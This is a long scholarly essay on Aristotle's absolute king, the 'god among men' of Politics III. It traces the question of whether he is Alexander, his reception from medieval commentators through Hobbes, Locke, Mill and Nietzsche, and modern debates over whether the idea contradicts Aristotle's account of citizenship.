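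Nagle (2000), in *Alexander and Aristotle's Pambasileus*, returns to the stronger claim, arguing that the absolute king of III.14 is "a real, existential king" who rules justly over cities and peoples, not a hypothetical element in a theory of distributive justice. According to Buekenhout, the argument depends on Aristotle's definition, which extends absolute kingship beyond a single city to "one or more nations". Nagle reasons that since Aristotle elsewhere discusses absolute rule only over a city, the definition must refer to something Aristotle had seen.

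The definition weakens Ehrenberg's claim that Aristotle never looked beyond a single city or people. But it does not point to Alexander in particular, since the kings of Persia had long ruled Greek cities in Asia Minor along with many other peoples. The contrast with the other passages is also incomplete, because Aristotle mentions the kings of India when he discusses superhuman rulers in Book VII. He also gives real examples of the other four kinds of king but none of this one, which would be strange if this was the kind his readers knew best.

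Kvapil (2024) argues for an ideological link from Aristotle's ideas about a ruler's unique virtue, through Alexander, to Seleucus I, who founded a kingdom in Asia after Alexander's death. Such a link would not settle whether Aristotle had Alexander in mind, because Alexander could have learned from Aristotle that a man of surpassing virtue should rule, and decided that he was such a man, without Aristotle agreeing.

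### Patronage

Aristotle might also have written about absolute kingship out of prudence. Jeff Miller argued in 1998 that Aristotle's ties to the Macedonian royal house must have affected how he presented monarchy in the *Politics*. Miller pointed out that Aristotle left Athens more than once when anti-Macedonian feeling was strong, and came back only when Macedon was in control. Aristotle therefore had reason to avoid saying that kingship was simply out of date.

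Buekenhout answers that Aristotle may have left for his own safety, which would show that the Athenians associated him with Macedon but not that he took part in its politics. The *Politics* is also poorly suited to pleasing a patron. In V.10 Aristotle describes attacks on three kings of Macedon, Archelaus, Amyntas and Philip, in a list that also includes tyrants, and he attributes some of these attacks to the kings' arrogance or sexual misconduct. Oswyn Murray, a historian of Greek ideas about kingship, thinks Aristotle used his apparent acceptance of a perfect king to disguise a devastating criticism of real ones. Miller could reply that a cautious man would hide his criticism this way. But then both praise and criticism would fit the theory, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against it.

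Charles Kahn made a different objection in 1990. Aristotle's views about kingship in Book III seem to conflict with his views about citizens, and Kahn thought that a philosophical explanation should look for the lines of thought that produce the conflict. He argued that the biographical explanation "does not solve this problem but makes it disappear", because it treats what Aristotle says about kings as a disguise. Kahn was willing to suppose that the passage alludes to Alexander, but he denied that the allusion would explain it.

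Kahn's objection does not show that the biographical account is false, since philosophers do sometimes write to please powerful people, even when the result is disappointing. It has more force against the assumption that biography is needed. Aristotle reaches the godlike man from the same premises about merit that he uses against oligarchs and democrats. Vander Waerdt likewise explains the preference for kingship by Aristotle's own account of the best way of life, without appealing to Macedon. Patronage could explain why Aristotle followed the argument this far, but it would not settle whether the argument is sound.

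### How Aristotle might have classed Alexander

Buekenhout gives three reasons why Aristotle would not have regarded Alexander as an absolute king. The first is Alexander's age. Aristotle compares a king to a father and expects him to be older than his subjects, and in the *History of Animals* he records that people called the wren both "old man" and "king". Alexander came to the throne at twenty and died at thirty-two. Aristotle's ethics offers better support than the remark about the wren, since he says there that young men can be good at mathematics but lack the experience that practical wisdom requires.

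The second reason is Alexander's temper. In 328 he killed his friend Cleitus in a quarrel at a banquet, and later authors made him an example of uncontrolled anger. The Roman writer Aelian quotes a letter in which Aristotle tries to calm him by saying that people get angry with their superiors, not their inferiors, and that Alexander has no equal. No other report comes closer to showing that Aristotle considered Alexander incomparable. But the letter's authenticity is doubtful, and its argument conflicts with the *Rhetoric*, where Aristotle says that people do get angry with inferiors who slight them. Even if Aristotle wrote the letter, he was trying to calm an angry man, and one would hardly address a man of perfect virtue that way.

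The third reason is less convincing. Buekenhout argues that kings benefit their subjects out of a kind of friendship, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle says that friendship is impossible between beings as unequal as a god and a man. A godlike Alexander could therefore not have been a benefactor. But this argument would disqualify every godlike king, including the one Aristotle says everyone should gladly obey. It also conflicts with a passage in the *Eudemian Ethics*, which Buekenhout acknowledges, where a god can be a benefactor.

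Buekenhout thinks that barbarian kingship, one of Aristotle's five kinds, fits Macedon best. Aristotle mentions that Macedon's early kings had won land for their people, like the kings of the heroic age. Such kings later lost much of their power in Sparta and among the Molossians of north-western Greece. The kings of Macedon kept theirs, which made them more like the kings of Persia. Their own subjects guarded them, as Aristotle expects of barbarian kings. Aristotle also names the Macedonians among warlike non-Greek peoples.

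William Greenwalt objects that the Macedonian royal family claimed descent from Argos, so Aristotle would have considered them Greek. Buekenhout replies that the category depends on the subjects, not the king, and that Aristotle approvingly quotes a line of Euripides about Greeks ruling barbarians. This is a good reply, though Aristotle never says where Macedon belongs.

If this classification is right, the conquest of Greece created a problem, since Aristotle did not think that Greeks should live under such a king. Buekenhout suggests that Aristotle urged Alexander to act towards the Greeks only as a general, as Agamemnon did at Troy. The terms that Aristotle uses for the Spartan kind of kingship, "leader" in war and general with full powers, closely match the titles that Philip and Alexander held over the Greeks. Buekenhout's suggestion would explain the advice that Plutarch reports, and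 it agrees with Aristotle's view that kings last longer when they have less power. Buekenhout acknowledges that this account of *On Kingship* is conjecture, but it fits the reports we have, which are hard to reconcile with the theory that Aristotle saw Alexander as an absolute king.

### The date of Book III

The identification also depends on when Aristotle wrote the passage, which nobody knows. Jaeger assigned Book III to an early plan for an ideal state, although he too connected the absolute king with Alexander. Kelsen dated it to after Aristotle's return to Athens, mainly because its subject matter belongs with the later books on constitutions. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but Kelsen then used the date to argue that Aristotle was responding to Athenian debates about Macedon. Ehrenberg doubted that anyone could work out the order in which Aristotle wrote the books.

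If Aristotle wrote the passage before 343, Alexander was a child he had not yet taught. If he wrote it between 343 and 336, Alexander was a prince, and Philip would have been the more obvious model. Aristotle could have been describing Alexander as a reigning king only if he wrote it after 336. If the comparison with a god refers to Alexander's own claims to divinity, the passage must be later still, because Alexander made those claims mostly in his last years. By then Aristotle had been living in Athens for some time.

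Part of Book V is easier to date. Aristotle mentions Philip's murder in V.10, so he was still working on that chapter after Alexander became king. In the same chapter he says that kingships no longer arise. A defender of the identification could say that Aristotle meant new kingships in Greek cities, or that he added the mention of the murder to an older text. But he makes no exception for Alexander there, although it was an obvious place to do so if he regarded his former pupil as a god among men.

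Richard Mulgan, quoted by Buekenhout, suggests a more modest connection. He finds it hard to believe that Aristotle could write about absolute rule without thinking of Alexander at all, but thinks Aristotle may have measured Alexander against the standard and concluded that he fell short.

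## Readers from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth

Western Europeans could not read the *Politics* until the 1260s, when William of Moerbeke, a Flemish churchman who had lived in the Byzantine Empire, translated it from Greek into Latin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Political Philosophy*, he probably finished before 1267. When he had no Latin word for a Greek institution, he sometimes spelled out the Greek word in Latin letters. Christoph Flüeler has listed about thirty commentaries on the book from the next century and a half. Philosophers in the Islamic world never had a complete translation. Al-Farabi, who in the tenth century described a ruler who was both philosopher and prophet, drew mainly on Plato, and Ibn Rushd wrote about Plato's *Republic* because he could not obtain the *Politics*.

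Most of the new Latin readers lived under kings and believed in one God. Latin has no articles, so Moerbeke's *sicut deum inter homines* can mean "like a god among men" or "like God among men". Some of his readers emphasized the second sense.

### Peter of Auvergne on the man without a law

Albert the Great, a German Dominican, wrote the first detailed Latin commentary on the whole *Politics* around 1265 or soon afterwards. His former pupil Thomas Aquinas began another, but it stops at 1280a6, in the middle of Book III and shortly before the godlike man appears. Peter of Auvergne, who taught in the arts faculty at Paris from 1272 to 1295, completed it, probably in the 1270s (McGrade, Kilcullen and Kempshall 2000, *Commentary and Questions on Book III of Aristotle's Politics*). His part became the standard guide to Moerbeke's translation. Publishers have printed the whole commentary under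 Aquinas's name, so readers could easily mistake Peter's views on kingship for Aquinas's.

Aristotle says that men of surpassing virtue are themselves a law, but he supports this mostly with the fable of the lions and the hares. Peter supplies an argument, which Simonetta (2011), in *Searching for an uneasy synthesis between Aristotelian political language and Christian political theology*, quotes in Latin. It runs roughly as follows:

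1. Law directs people towards the purpose of the constitution.
2. Most people cannot direct themselves there well enough, so they need a law to do it. These people are the citizens.
3. Men of surpassing virtue already have this direction within themselves.
4. The reason for making laws therefore does not apply to them, and anyone who tried to legislate for them would deserve ridicule.
5. So they are not citizens.

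Peter's argument is better than the fable because it relies on the man's virtue rather than his strength. But Peter makes freedom from law depend on whether a man can direct himself, whereas Aristotle makes it depend on how far he surpasses other people. On Peter's view, a city where everyone could direct himself would have no citizens, yet Aristotle's best city is supposed to consist of good men who live under law together. Peter also treats law only as guidance for the person who obeys it. Laws also tell other people what to expect from him, which they might want to know however good he is.

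In chapter 16, the defenders of law warn that anyone who puts a man in power adds a beast. Peter replies that a man sometimes acts by his intellect, using his senses only as far as he needs them, and then he acts by something divine in him. At other times appetite mixes with his reasoning, and the warning applies only then. A city that obeys a man while he acts by his intellect is therefore obeying something divine. This supplies the exception that Aristotle's verdict lacked, but it is weaker than it looks, because Peter says only that a man *sometimes* acts this way, whereas the city is supposed to make him king for life.

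Peter also has to deal with the summation argument of chapter 11. He builds on Aristotle's passing remark that some crowds hardly differ from animals and divides all peoples into two classes. In a bestial multitude nobody has much reason, and combining them does not help, so they should not rule in any way. In a rational multitude everyone has some reason and listens to good arguments, and such a people would govern better than a few virtuous men. Peter then asks where anyone could find such a people. Simonetta traces this pessimism to Augustine, who thought that since the Fall people had been driven by their appetites and needed rulers to restrain them. On this reading, Peter's king is a man who seems to have escaped the effects of the Fall.

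But Peter thinks that even a virtuous people should have a king if one man surpasses them all in virtue. He finds support in Aristotle's remark that *perhaps* the people should choose magistrates and examine their conduct. Peter explains that Aristotle added "perhaps" because this would be a mistake in a city with one outstanding man whom the others are born to obey. Chen (2023), in *Optimus vir, optima lex*, points out that Peter elsewhere gives a well-ordered people the power to elect their ruler and correct him. If the exception for an outstanding man holds, the people lose that power just when they give one man the most authority.

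Peter argues, as Aristotle does not in these chapters, that the best government is the one most like government in living bodies and in the universe, where a single principle rules, and so it is right for everyone to obey the best man joyfully. Aristotle compared ruling the godlike man to ruling Zeus, which shows at most that the others should not rule *him*. Peter's comparison goes further, making one-man rule the natural pattern for every city.

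Peter reads Aristotle's difficult remark in chapter 17 about parts and wholes as Jowett later did. On this reading, a part does not naturally exceed its whole, and the man of surpassing virtue exceeds all the others, so the others are a part in relation to him. But his exceeding the others does not make them a part of him. It shows only that they are not a whole of which he is a part, and nobody had supposed that they were.

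### The best man or the best law

Peter later wrote a second commentary in the form of questions, the *Questiones super I-VII libros Politicorum*. Its editor, Toste, dates it to between late 1291 and 1296. In one question, Peter considers whether the best man or the best laws should rule a city. He answers that the best man is better in himself and the best law is better only accidentally. A man has reason of his own, whereas a law is rational only because a reasoning person made it, and Peter thinks an effect cannot be more rational than its cause. But passion disturbs even very good men, so law has an advantage in matters that a general rule can settle.

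The principle about causes seems doubtful. A lawmaker can write a rule when he is calm and want to break it when he is angry, and at that moment his law is more rational than he is. Peter's formula was still popular, perhaps because either side could use it. Radulphus Brito, who repeated it in the late 1290s, concluded that since such excellent men are rare, cities should leave as much as possible to law.

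Giles of Rome had given kings a simpler answer in *De regimine principum* (*On the Government of Princes*), which he wrote between 1277 and 1280 for the boy who became Philip IV of France. He places the king below natural law, which God has impressed on every human mind, but above positive law, which human rulers make. The king is above positive law because he makes it, it binds people only through his authority, and somebody has to correct it when it fails in a particular case. The defenders of law in Aristotle's *Politics* had said that asking for intellect to rule means asking for god to rule. Giles agrees, but says that God does rule whenever a ruler follows right reason and natural law.

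Giles's reasons for putting the king above positive law do not require him to be godlike. Every king makes laws, whatever his character, so they apply to good and bad kings alike. Aristotle exempted a particular man from law because of his virtue, whereas Giles exempts whoever holds the office and then urges him to be virtuous. Natural law is supposed to restrain the king, but Chen doubts that it would restrain him much, because Giles leaves its requirements vague. Chen also thinks that the king's submission to God makes him more exalted.

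Godfrey of Fontaines, a theologian at Paris, came to the opposite conclusion about law. He describes the ideal prince as a man of heroic virtue who is almost divine, but still wants as much as possible to be decided by law, since passion can disturb even him. In his view, the prince's right to govern comes from the whole community. Godfrey was answering whether a prince may impose a tax for the common good when the need for it is not obvious, and whether his subjects have to pay it. He thought that the subjects, being free, had to consent. The question mattered in practice because kings who claimed to know the common good better than their subjects were usually asking them for money. Chen cites Matthew Kempshall's view that Godfrey was commenting on the taxes Philip IV raised for his wars between 1294 and 1296.

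The Franciscan Gerald Odonis favoured the best man more strongly than Peter did. In his commentary on the *Ethics*, written at Toulouse in 1323–25, he asks whether a city is better off with a good man and no good law or with good law and no good man, and he chooses the man. He argues that law is dead and written on dead skin, whereas a good man is living justice. In his view, a judge should disregard legal procedure if it gets in the way of justice, and a sovereign prince should govern above the laws "like God". He answers the objection that all men have passions by saying that the best man overcomes them, as Christ did. Chen observes that Odonis never seems to consider that such a ruler might abuse his power. The comparison with Christ hardly helps, since no Christian would have expected an actual king to be as free from sin.

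### Kings in England and France

The English philosopher Walter Burley thought his own king, Edward III, was a man of surpassing virtue. He wrote his commentary on the *Politics* between 1339 and 1342, borrowing much of it from Peter but adding some remarks about England. Lambertini, in *Burley's Commentary on the Politics*, counts 36 surviving manuscripts, more than there are of Albert's or Aquinas's commentaries. Burley says that when one man surpasses everyone else in virtue, the others do not lose honour by obeying him. Each is content with his own rank, wants the king to be honoured, and feels that he reigns in the king and with him. As proof, Burley cites Edward, whose surpassing virtue, he says, had brought the English people into the greatest harmony.

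This answers Aristotle's objection in chapter 10 that everyone else loses honour. But Aristotle meant the offices themselves, and a subject who feels that he reigns with the king may not hold one. Events also undercut Burley's example. In the winter of 1340–41, Edward dismissed his leading ministers and quarrelled openly with the archbishop of Canterbury. Parliament then forced concessions from him, which he revoked within the year.

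Burley also says that even in a kingdom the many rule in a way, if one counts the king, the nobles and the wise men together. Together they know at least as much as the king alone, and can do at least as much. He says this is why the king summons parliament for difficult business. This view undermines the comparison with Aristotle's man, who apparently has to govern better alone than any group that includes him. Edward did not meet this standard if he knew more with his parliament than without it. Cary Nederman, whose work Lambertini discusses, thinks Burley's real solution was for the king to share his rule with the great baronial families.

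In the 1370s, Nicole Oresme translated the *Politics* into French for Charles V and added long explanations. He was willing to criticise Aristotle, but he kept kingship as the best constitution. Sherman (1995), in *Imaging Aristotle*, argues that Oresme also planned the pictures in the king's two copies. At the front of each, the three bad constitutions face the three good ones. The tyrant wears armour and has a money bag, and his men torture his subjects. The good king sits at the top of the opposite page, and counsellors on benches on either side talk to him and to one another. In one copy he wears the blue and gold mantle of the kings of France. Charles could see that Aristotle's best constitution was his own, but the picture shows a king who consults people, which an absolute king need not do.

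Oresme had already attacked princes who profited by debasing the coinage in *De moneta*, a treatise on money written by 1356. He says that a kingdom whose prince far exceeds his subjects in wealth and power is a monster, like a man whose head is too heavy for his body. He also compares the prince to the leading voice in a choir, which spoils the music if it is too loud. Aristotle had used a painted foot and a chorus to explain why cities send outstanding men away. Oresme applies the same idea of proportion to the king, and his remedy is to limit what the king may take. But he is discussing wealth and power, so he leaves open whether a king could have too much virtue.

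### Hobbes on acknowledging equality

The medieval commentators disagreed about whether law should bind the best man, but most of them accepted that his virtue gave him some claim to rule. Thomas Hobbes rejected that claim in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues in chapter 13 that people are by nature roughly equal. One man may be stronger or cleverer than another, but not by enough to claim a benefit that the other could not claim as well. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in intelligence than in strength. His evidence is that nearly everyone believes few others are as wise as he is, so everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and Hobbes thinks there is no better sign that something is equally distributed.

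This would not trouble Aristotle much, since he agrees that most people are too alike for one of them to rule the rest, and he is asking about an exception. But *Equality in Hobbes with Reference to Aristotle* (2009) observes that Hobbes likes to state a principle in its boldest form before he qualifies it, and the qualification in chapter 15 is harder for Aristotle to answer. Hobbes says that people should acknowledge equality if nature has made them equal, and even if it has not, because people who think themselves equal "will not enter into conditions of peace, but upon equal terms". He makes this his ninth law of nature, meaning a rule that reason discovers for keeping the peace, and calls breaking it pride.

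Hobbes changed the question from what a superior man deserves to what other people will accept. Aristotle could reply that the godlike man's subjects obey him gladly, so there is no threat to peace. Hobbes would probably say that their consent is then what makes him their ruler. They could have given the same authority to a man of ordinary character. Hobbes preferred absolute monarchy, but he denied that being better than everyone else could give a man a right to it.

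In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes names Aristotle and attacks the claim in Book I that some people are natural masters and others natural slaves. He says that very few people are so foolish that they would rather be governed by others than govern themselves. He adds that men who think themselves wise rarely win when they fight men who distrust their own wisdom. His argument also applies to the godlike man, though he does not mention him there.

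### Locke on godlike princes

John Locke was more willing to grant that some people are better than others. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he says that age, virtue and merit may give a person a just precedence (§54). He thinks this is compatible with the equality that matters to him, each person's right not to be subject to anyone else's will. Aristotle's principle of distributive justice therefore does not apply, because Locke does not regard authority over others as a good that a city distributes to the deserving.

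Locke comes closest to the godlike man when he discusses prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good without the direction of the law, and sometimes against it. He thinks every government needs some of this power, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. To stop a fire from spreading, for example, somebody may have to pull down an innocent man's house. The English had allowed their wisest and best kings the most prerogative, because they could see that these kings used it for the people's benefit.

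Locke writes in §166 that "such God-like Princes" had some title to arbitrary power, by the argument that absolute monarchy is the best government because God governs the universe that way. Peter and Burley had both used this argument. Locke leaves it unrefuted for a prince who shares God's wisdom and goodness, and considers what happens after that prince dies. His successors have different aims, but they cite his actions as precedents and claim a right to do to the people's harm what he did for their good. The people have sometimes recovered their rights only after serious disorders. According to Locke, this is why people say that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to liberty.

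Aristotle had worried that a king's sons might be worse than their father. Locke argues that a good king's success teaches people not to insist on limits, which allows a bad son to do more damage. A defender of Aristotle could answer that a man who rules by his incomparable virtue sets no precedent for anyone who lacks it. This is logically right, but people find it hard to distinguish the man from the office. Giles of Rome had conflated the two in a book of advice for a prince.

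Locke draws his evidence in this passage from English history and does not discuss the *Politics*. He also leaves the people a poor remedy if they disagree with their ruler about whether he is using prerogative for their good. No judge on earth can decide between them, he says, and the people can only appeal to heaven, which in practice means taking up arms.

### Mill on the good despot

Hegel, who saw Alexander in Aristotle's man above the law, admired what such an individual could do, but John Stuart Mill was more interested in how such a person's rule would affect everyone else. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejects as a serious mistake about good government the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot.

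Mill says the despot would need to be all-seeing as well as good, because he would have to know how every branch of the administration was working in every district, with only the same twenty-four hours in a day as the humblest labourer. The opponents of kingship in III.16 had made a similar objection. Mill then grants that the despot could do it, but the result would be a man of superhuman mental activity "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill argues that people develop their abilities by using them, and few will take the trouble to think about public affairs if their thoughts can have no effect. Their feelings would narrow too, since a person who has nothing to do for his country will not care about it.

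This ought to worry Aristotle more than most of the objections he considers, since he counts on taking turns in office to train the citizens. A king who makes every decision himself deprives them of that practice, however good his decisions are. Aristotle could answer that people would still be able to practise courage, generosity and friendship in private life, but that would leave out a large part of practical wisdom, because only the king would have to deliberate about the common good.

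Mill also asks whether a despot could avoid the problem by allowing a free press and elected councils while keeping the final decision for himself. This would remove many of the evils of despotism. But because he had educated the public, sooner or later it would turn against one of his policies. If he gave way, he would in effect be a constitutional king. If he did not, he would have to silence his people or live in permanent conflict with them. Perhaps a godlike man could persuade them every time, but then he would hardly need absolute power.

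Mill allowed exceptions. He accepted a temporary dictatorship in an emergency if the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to freedom, as Solon and Pittacus had done. Pittacus was also Aristotle's example of an elected dictator. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called despotism legitimate over peoples he considered barbarians if it aimed at their improvement. He had practical experience of such rule, having worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years. His exception for despotism resembles Aristotle's claim that some peoples are suited to kings, and it has a similar defect, since the rulers decide when their subjects are ready to govern themselves.

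### Nietzsche on ostracism

Mill was answering a common saying, and he does not discuss what a free people should do with an outstanding man among them. Friedrich Nietzsche took up that question in "Homer's Contest" (1872), one of five prefaces to unwritten books that he gave to Cosima Wagner that Christmas. He argues that the Greeks believed people developed their talents by competing, and that they regarded envy of a rival as a useful gift from the gods when it drove a man to do better.

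Nietzsche's main evidence is a saying from the people of Ephesus. According to the philosopher Heraclitus, when they banished a man named Hermodorus, they said that nobody among them should be the best, and that anyone who was should be so elsewhere, among other people. Nietzsche explains that having one best man would end the contest, and the life of the Greek state depended on it. The Greeks therefore wanted "a second genius" as protection against a genius. He accepts that cities later used ostracism as a safety valve, to get rid of party leaders who might do something drastic. But he thinks cities originally sent away the man who towered over the others to stimulate the rest to compete again.

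Nietzsche argues that the man without rivals suffers too. After Miltiades won the battle of Marathon, he had no equal in Athens. He then used the city's money and his own reputation to pursue a private grudge on the island of Paros, and ended in disgrace. This is one case, and Miltiades may always have been vindictive, but it gives a reason to doubt that a man's character would stay the same once he had no equals.

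Nietzsche's history is questionable. The Athenians began by ostracising friends of the tyrants, which suggests that ostracism at Athens was a safety valve from the beginning. The decision at Ephesus also differed from the Athenian procedure. Still, his justification covers the exile of a man for his virtue, which Aristotle's comparisons do not. If Nietzsche is right, even virtue can do harm when it is so great that nobody else tries to match it.

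Nietzsche does not mention the godlike man, and his argument may not work in that case. A contest needs rivals who are fairly evenly matched. If a man's virtue were beyond comparison, the others might not regard him as a competitor, and they could go on competing among themselves while he governed. Nietzsche would have to show that the man's mere presence discouraged them.

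## Scholars on the contradiction, 1887 to 1992

Hobbes, Locke and Mill asked whether a superior man ought to rule. Since the late nineteenth century, classical scholars have asked the narrower question of whether Aristotle contradicts the rest of the *Politics* by saying that such a man should. In *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, the 2012 dissertation that became his book, Riesbeck observes that scholars had been finding a contradiction for over a century.

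### The charge

The charge of inconsistency has three parts:

1. A city is a community of free and equal citizens who take turns at ruling, yet the godlike man rules it alone for life.
2. Citizens acquire practical wisdom by holding office, yet he holds all the power that office brings.
3. He is no part of the city, yet he is its king.

The conflict with equality follows from Aristotle's own definitions, so it is more than a complaint about unfairness. A citizen is someone entitled to take part in deliberating or judging, and a city is a body of such people large enough for a self-sufficient life (1275b17–21). Under an absolute king, only one man is entitled to decide anything. He is therefore the only citizen, and because one man is not a city, the best constitution would abolish the community it was supposed to organise. Riesbeck calls this the paradox of monarchy.

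The problem about practical wisdom comes from III.4 (1277b25–30), where Aristotle says that practical wisdom is the one virtue peculiar to a ruler and that a subject needs only true opinion. He compares the subject to a man who makes flutes and the ruler to the man who plays them. This does no harm to citizens who take turns ruling, since those who are subjects this year may rule next year. But the subjects of a king for life would never rule. Aristotle also thinks that nobody is fully good without practical wisdom, so the king would stop his subjects from becoming good men in a city that exists to make them good. Bielskis (2023), in *The Best Constitution for the Flourishing Lives*, still finds Aristotle's praise of monarchy hard to fit with his teleology, his view that things have natural ends.

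The citizens might not accept it either. As Vander Waerdt points out, Aristotle criticises Plato in Book II for giving power permanently to the same people, because this will cause conflict among spirited and warlike men (1264b6–15). The citizens of Aristotle's own best city are spirited too, and in VII.7 he says that spirit makes people want to command and to be free.

The last part of the charge is that Aristotle says the king does not belong to the city, even though he holds its highest office. If the definition of a citizen is applied strictly, the city has no citizens at all, because the king is too good to be part of it and his subjects have no share in office.

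### A rare case, or an early one

One reply is that the problem will never arise. Finlayson, in *Aristotle and William H. Riker*, attributes this view to W. L. Newman, whose four-volume commentary on the *Politics* appeared between 1887 and 1902, and to Richard Mulgan. He says both regard the man of superlative virtue as an empty hypothesis. Aristotle does say that such superiority is not easy to find, and he plans his best city without it. Charles Kahn observed in 1990 that this reverses Plato's order. Plato starts from the ideal ruler and accepts law when no such man exists, whereas Aristotle starts from shared government under law and makes the godlike king the only exception.

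Riesbeck suggests that the godlike man, even as an empty hypothesis, strengthens the case for the many by showing how good someone would have to be to defeat it. This explains why a defender of ordinary citizens might bring him up.

But if Aristotle's standard of justice requires a constitution that his definition of a city rules out, the two conflict however rare such a man is, even if none is ever born. Aristotle also comes back to this ruler in four chapters, which he would hardly have done if he thought the case never arose. And Mulgan's own view that the king's virtue is measured relative to his subjects makes the case less rare.

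Jaeger's theory that Aristotle gradually moved away from Plato would explain the conflict as a change of mind. In work published in 1912 and 1923, he assigned Books II, III, VII and VIII of the *Politics* to Aristotle's early period and Books IV to VI to a later one, after Aristotle and his school had collected descriptions of about 150 constitutions. Every passage on the godlike man is in Book III or Book VII, so the idea could date from Aristotle's Platonic youth. The theory would also explain why Aristotle concentrates on absolute kingship in III.15 but recommends a king with limited powers in V.11.

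This theory divides the *Politics* in the wrong place. Book III contains the definition of a citizen, the defence of the many and the rule that equals should take turns, as well as the king who overrides them. In VII.14 Aristotle puts the exception for godlike rulers right beside the rule that everyone must take turns, so he evidently held both views at once. That passage is also evidence against blaming careless composition, even if Richard Robinson, who translated Books III and IV, had some reason to call the order of thought in the *Politics* "annoyingly inconsequential".

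Later scholars found other faults in Jaeger's theory. Christopher Rowe and Pierre Pellegrin pointed to IV.1, where Aristotle says that a single science studies the best constitution, the best that a given people can manage, and how to preserve an existing one. A trainer likewise must know which exercise is best for the finest body and which suits most people. A writer who thinks this can describe an ideal king in one book and a cautious Spartan one in another without changing his mind. Buekenhout adds that Jaeger's contrast is unfair to Plato. The advice in V.11 that kingship lasts longer when it is moderate, with Sparta as the example, already appears in the third book of his *Laws*. A few scholars, including John Rist and Eckart Schütrumpf, still defended modified versions of Jaeger's theory around 1990.

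### What "not comparable" means

Mulgan also published a short note in 1974 on the phrase "not comparable", which is central to the argument of III.13. Some scholars take it to mean that the godlike man has more virtue than everyone else combined. Mulgan thought that the man's virtue differs from other people's in kind, and Buekenhout agrees that the technical sense of the Greek word supports this reading. The strength of the argument from justice depends on which reading is adopted.

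On the first reading, the man's virtue outweighs that of all the others combined. This fits the surrounding chapters well, because Aristotle has just compared the many with the few by adding up what each side contributes, and in III.17 he says that the man's virtue exceeds that of all the rest. Riesbeck states the condition for kingship in these terms. But proportional justice then gives the man only the largest share of authority and leaves some for everyone else. His claim also depends on the size of the population. If his merit is 100 and every other citizen's is 1, he outweighs the rest in a city of 80 but not in a city of 200, although nobody has become better or worse. Aristotle might accept this up to a point, since he connects the early kings with small cities, but it is odd for someone like a god, whose standing presumably would not depend on how many other citizens there were.

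The combined reading is harder to reconcile with the best city. Riesbeck remarks that if the citizens as a whole were extremely virtuous, no smaller group among them could be superior enough to deserve special treatment. The king would then be least likely to appear in the best city, though that is where Aristotle is most definite that everyone should obey him.

Keyt's account of the best city turns this difficulty into an impossibility, because he argues that practical wisdom has no degrees. It is the capacity to hit the target every time in practical matters, so a person either has it or lacks it, and everyone who has it has the same amount. In his reconstruction, all the citizens who have reached their mental prime, at about fifty, therefore deserve equal shares of authority. If each of them counts as 1, nobody can count as more than 1, so nobody can exceed two of them together, let alone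 the whole body. A king could deserve to rule these men only because of something other than greater practical wisdom.

Practical wisdom may not be all or nothing. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people can be more or less just and brave (1173a20–22), and he thinks that full justice and courage depend on practical wisdom. Still, Keyt's claim shows why the difference in kind is attractive. If the king has a higher sort of virtue, such as the heroic virtue of *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1, then no number of ordinary good men will match him, just as many good chess players may not add up to one good singer. It no longer matters whether he surpasses the others one by one or all together, and the summation argument cannot be used against him.

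This reading also has problems. Aristotle says that the man would suffer injustice because he is "so unequal" to the others, which sounds like a difference in amount. And a difference in kind does not by itself make anyone better, so Keyt, in 1985 and 1991, also requires the king's virtue to be superior. The argument for giving him all authority still needs the difference in kind, but the text it comes from is mostly about excess.

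If the man merely outweighed the others in virtue, he would still be part of the city, though a very large part. If his virtue is of another kind, it is easier to see why Aristotle says that he is not part of the city. Keyt suggests that the remark means only that the man should not share authority with others. This removes the contradiction, since someone can rule a city without sharing power in it. But the remark then no longer supports the conclusion that he should rule alone, because that is already what it means.

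Keyt answers the charge of inconsistency more broadly by arguing that Aristotle applies one principle, that authority should match worth, to different facts. The principle supports shared government when the citizens are equal, greater authority for the many when they are better as a body, and complete authority for one man when his worth has no common measure with that of the others. Political equality is therefore a consequence of the principle when citizens are equal in worth, not a basic assumption. Keyt rejects the explanation that Aristotle was trying to please Platonists with the best city, Athenians with the defence of the many, and Macedonians with the king.

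This is a good reply to the complaint that the king's rule is unfair. It does not address the definitions, because a principle for distributing a city's offices presupposes that the city will still exist afterwards. It also leaves the subjects without the offices they need to acquire practical wisdom.

### A king who gives his subjects leisure

Vander Waerdt took up that problem in 1985 and argued that the citizens of the best city have something better to do than govern it. In VII.14, Aristotle says that war is for the sake of peace, occupation for the sake of leisure, and the useful for the sake of the noble. Politics is an occupation, and if no outstanding man is available, the citizens have to share the work of ruling. A king would free them to spend their lives on the activities that the work was for.

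Aristotle calls the virtue people need for leisure *philosophia*. Vander Waerdt follows Carnes Lord in reading the word broadly to include music, poetry and the other arts, because Aristotle does not expect every citizen to be capable of theoretical study. He also relies on VII.3, where Aristotle says that an active life need not involve other people. Thinking for its own sake is a kind of action, and a city with no neighbours could still be active internally. If so, men who gave up politics for culture would not be idle, and could be happier and better than if they had governed themselves.

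Vander Waerdt also argues that a king would make the city more stable. Spirit binds fellow citizens together and makes them value their freedom, but it also makes men want to rule others. Citizens who are used to competing for office may start looking to conquer foreigners, as the Spartans did. A musical education can calm them somewhat, but under a king they would no longer face the temptation that political life keeps creating.

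Vander Waerdt argues that spirited men would agree because spirit is also the source of their ambition to be good, and education can direct this ambition towards culture. He cites Aristotle's remark in II.7 that people who want pleasures that depend on nobody else should look for a cure in philosophy (1267a10–12). However, Aristotle is discussing the causes of crime there, not a citizen's wish to take his turn as a magistrate.

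The king also needs a reason to rule. In the *Republic*, the philosophers who have left the cave and seen the good do not want to return and govern, so Socrates has to compel them. Aristotle objects in II.5 that Plato deprives the guardians of happiness, and asks who in the city will be happy if they are not. Vander Waerdt infers that Aristotle wanted a ruler who would be happy ruling. This man of heroic virtue would find happiness in great deeds for the city, while his subjects would find it in leisure. Vander Waerdt also sees support in a saying about kings and philosophers that Themistius attributes to Aristotle, although the king in that saying needs advisers.

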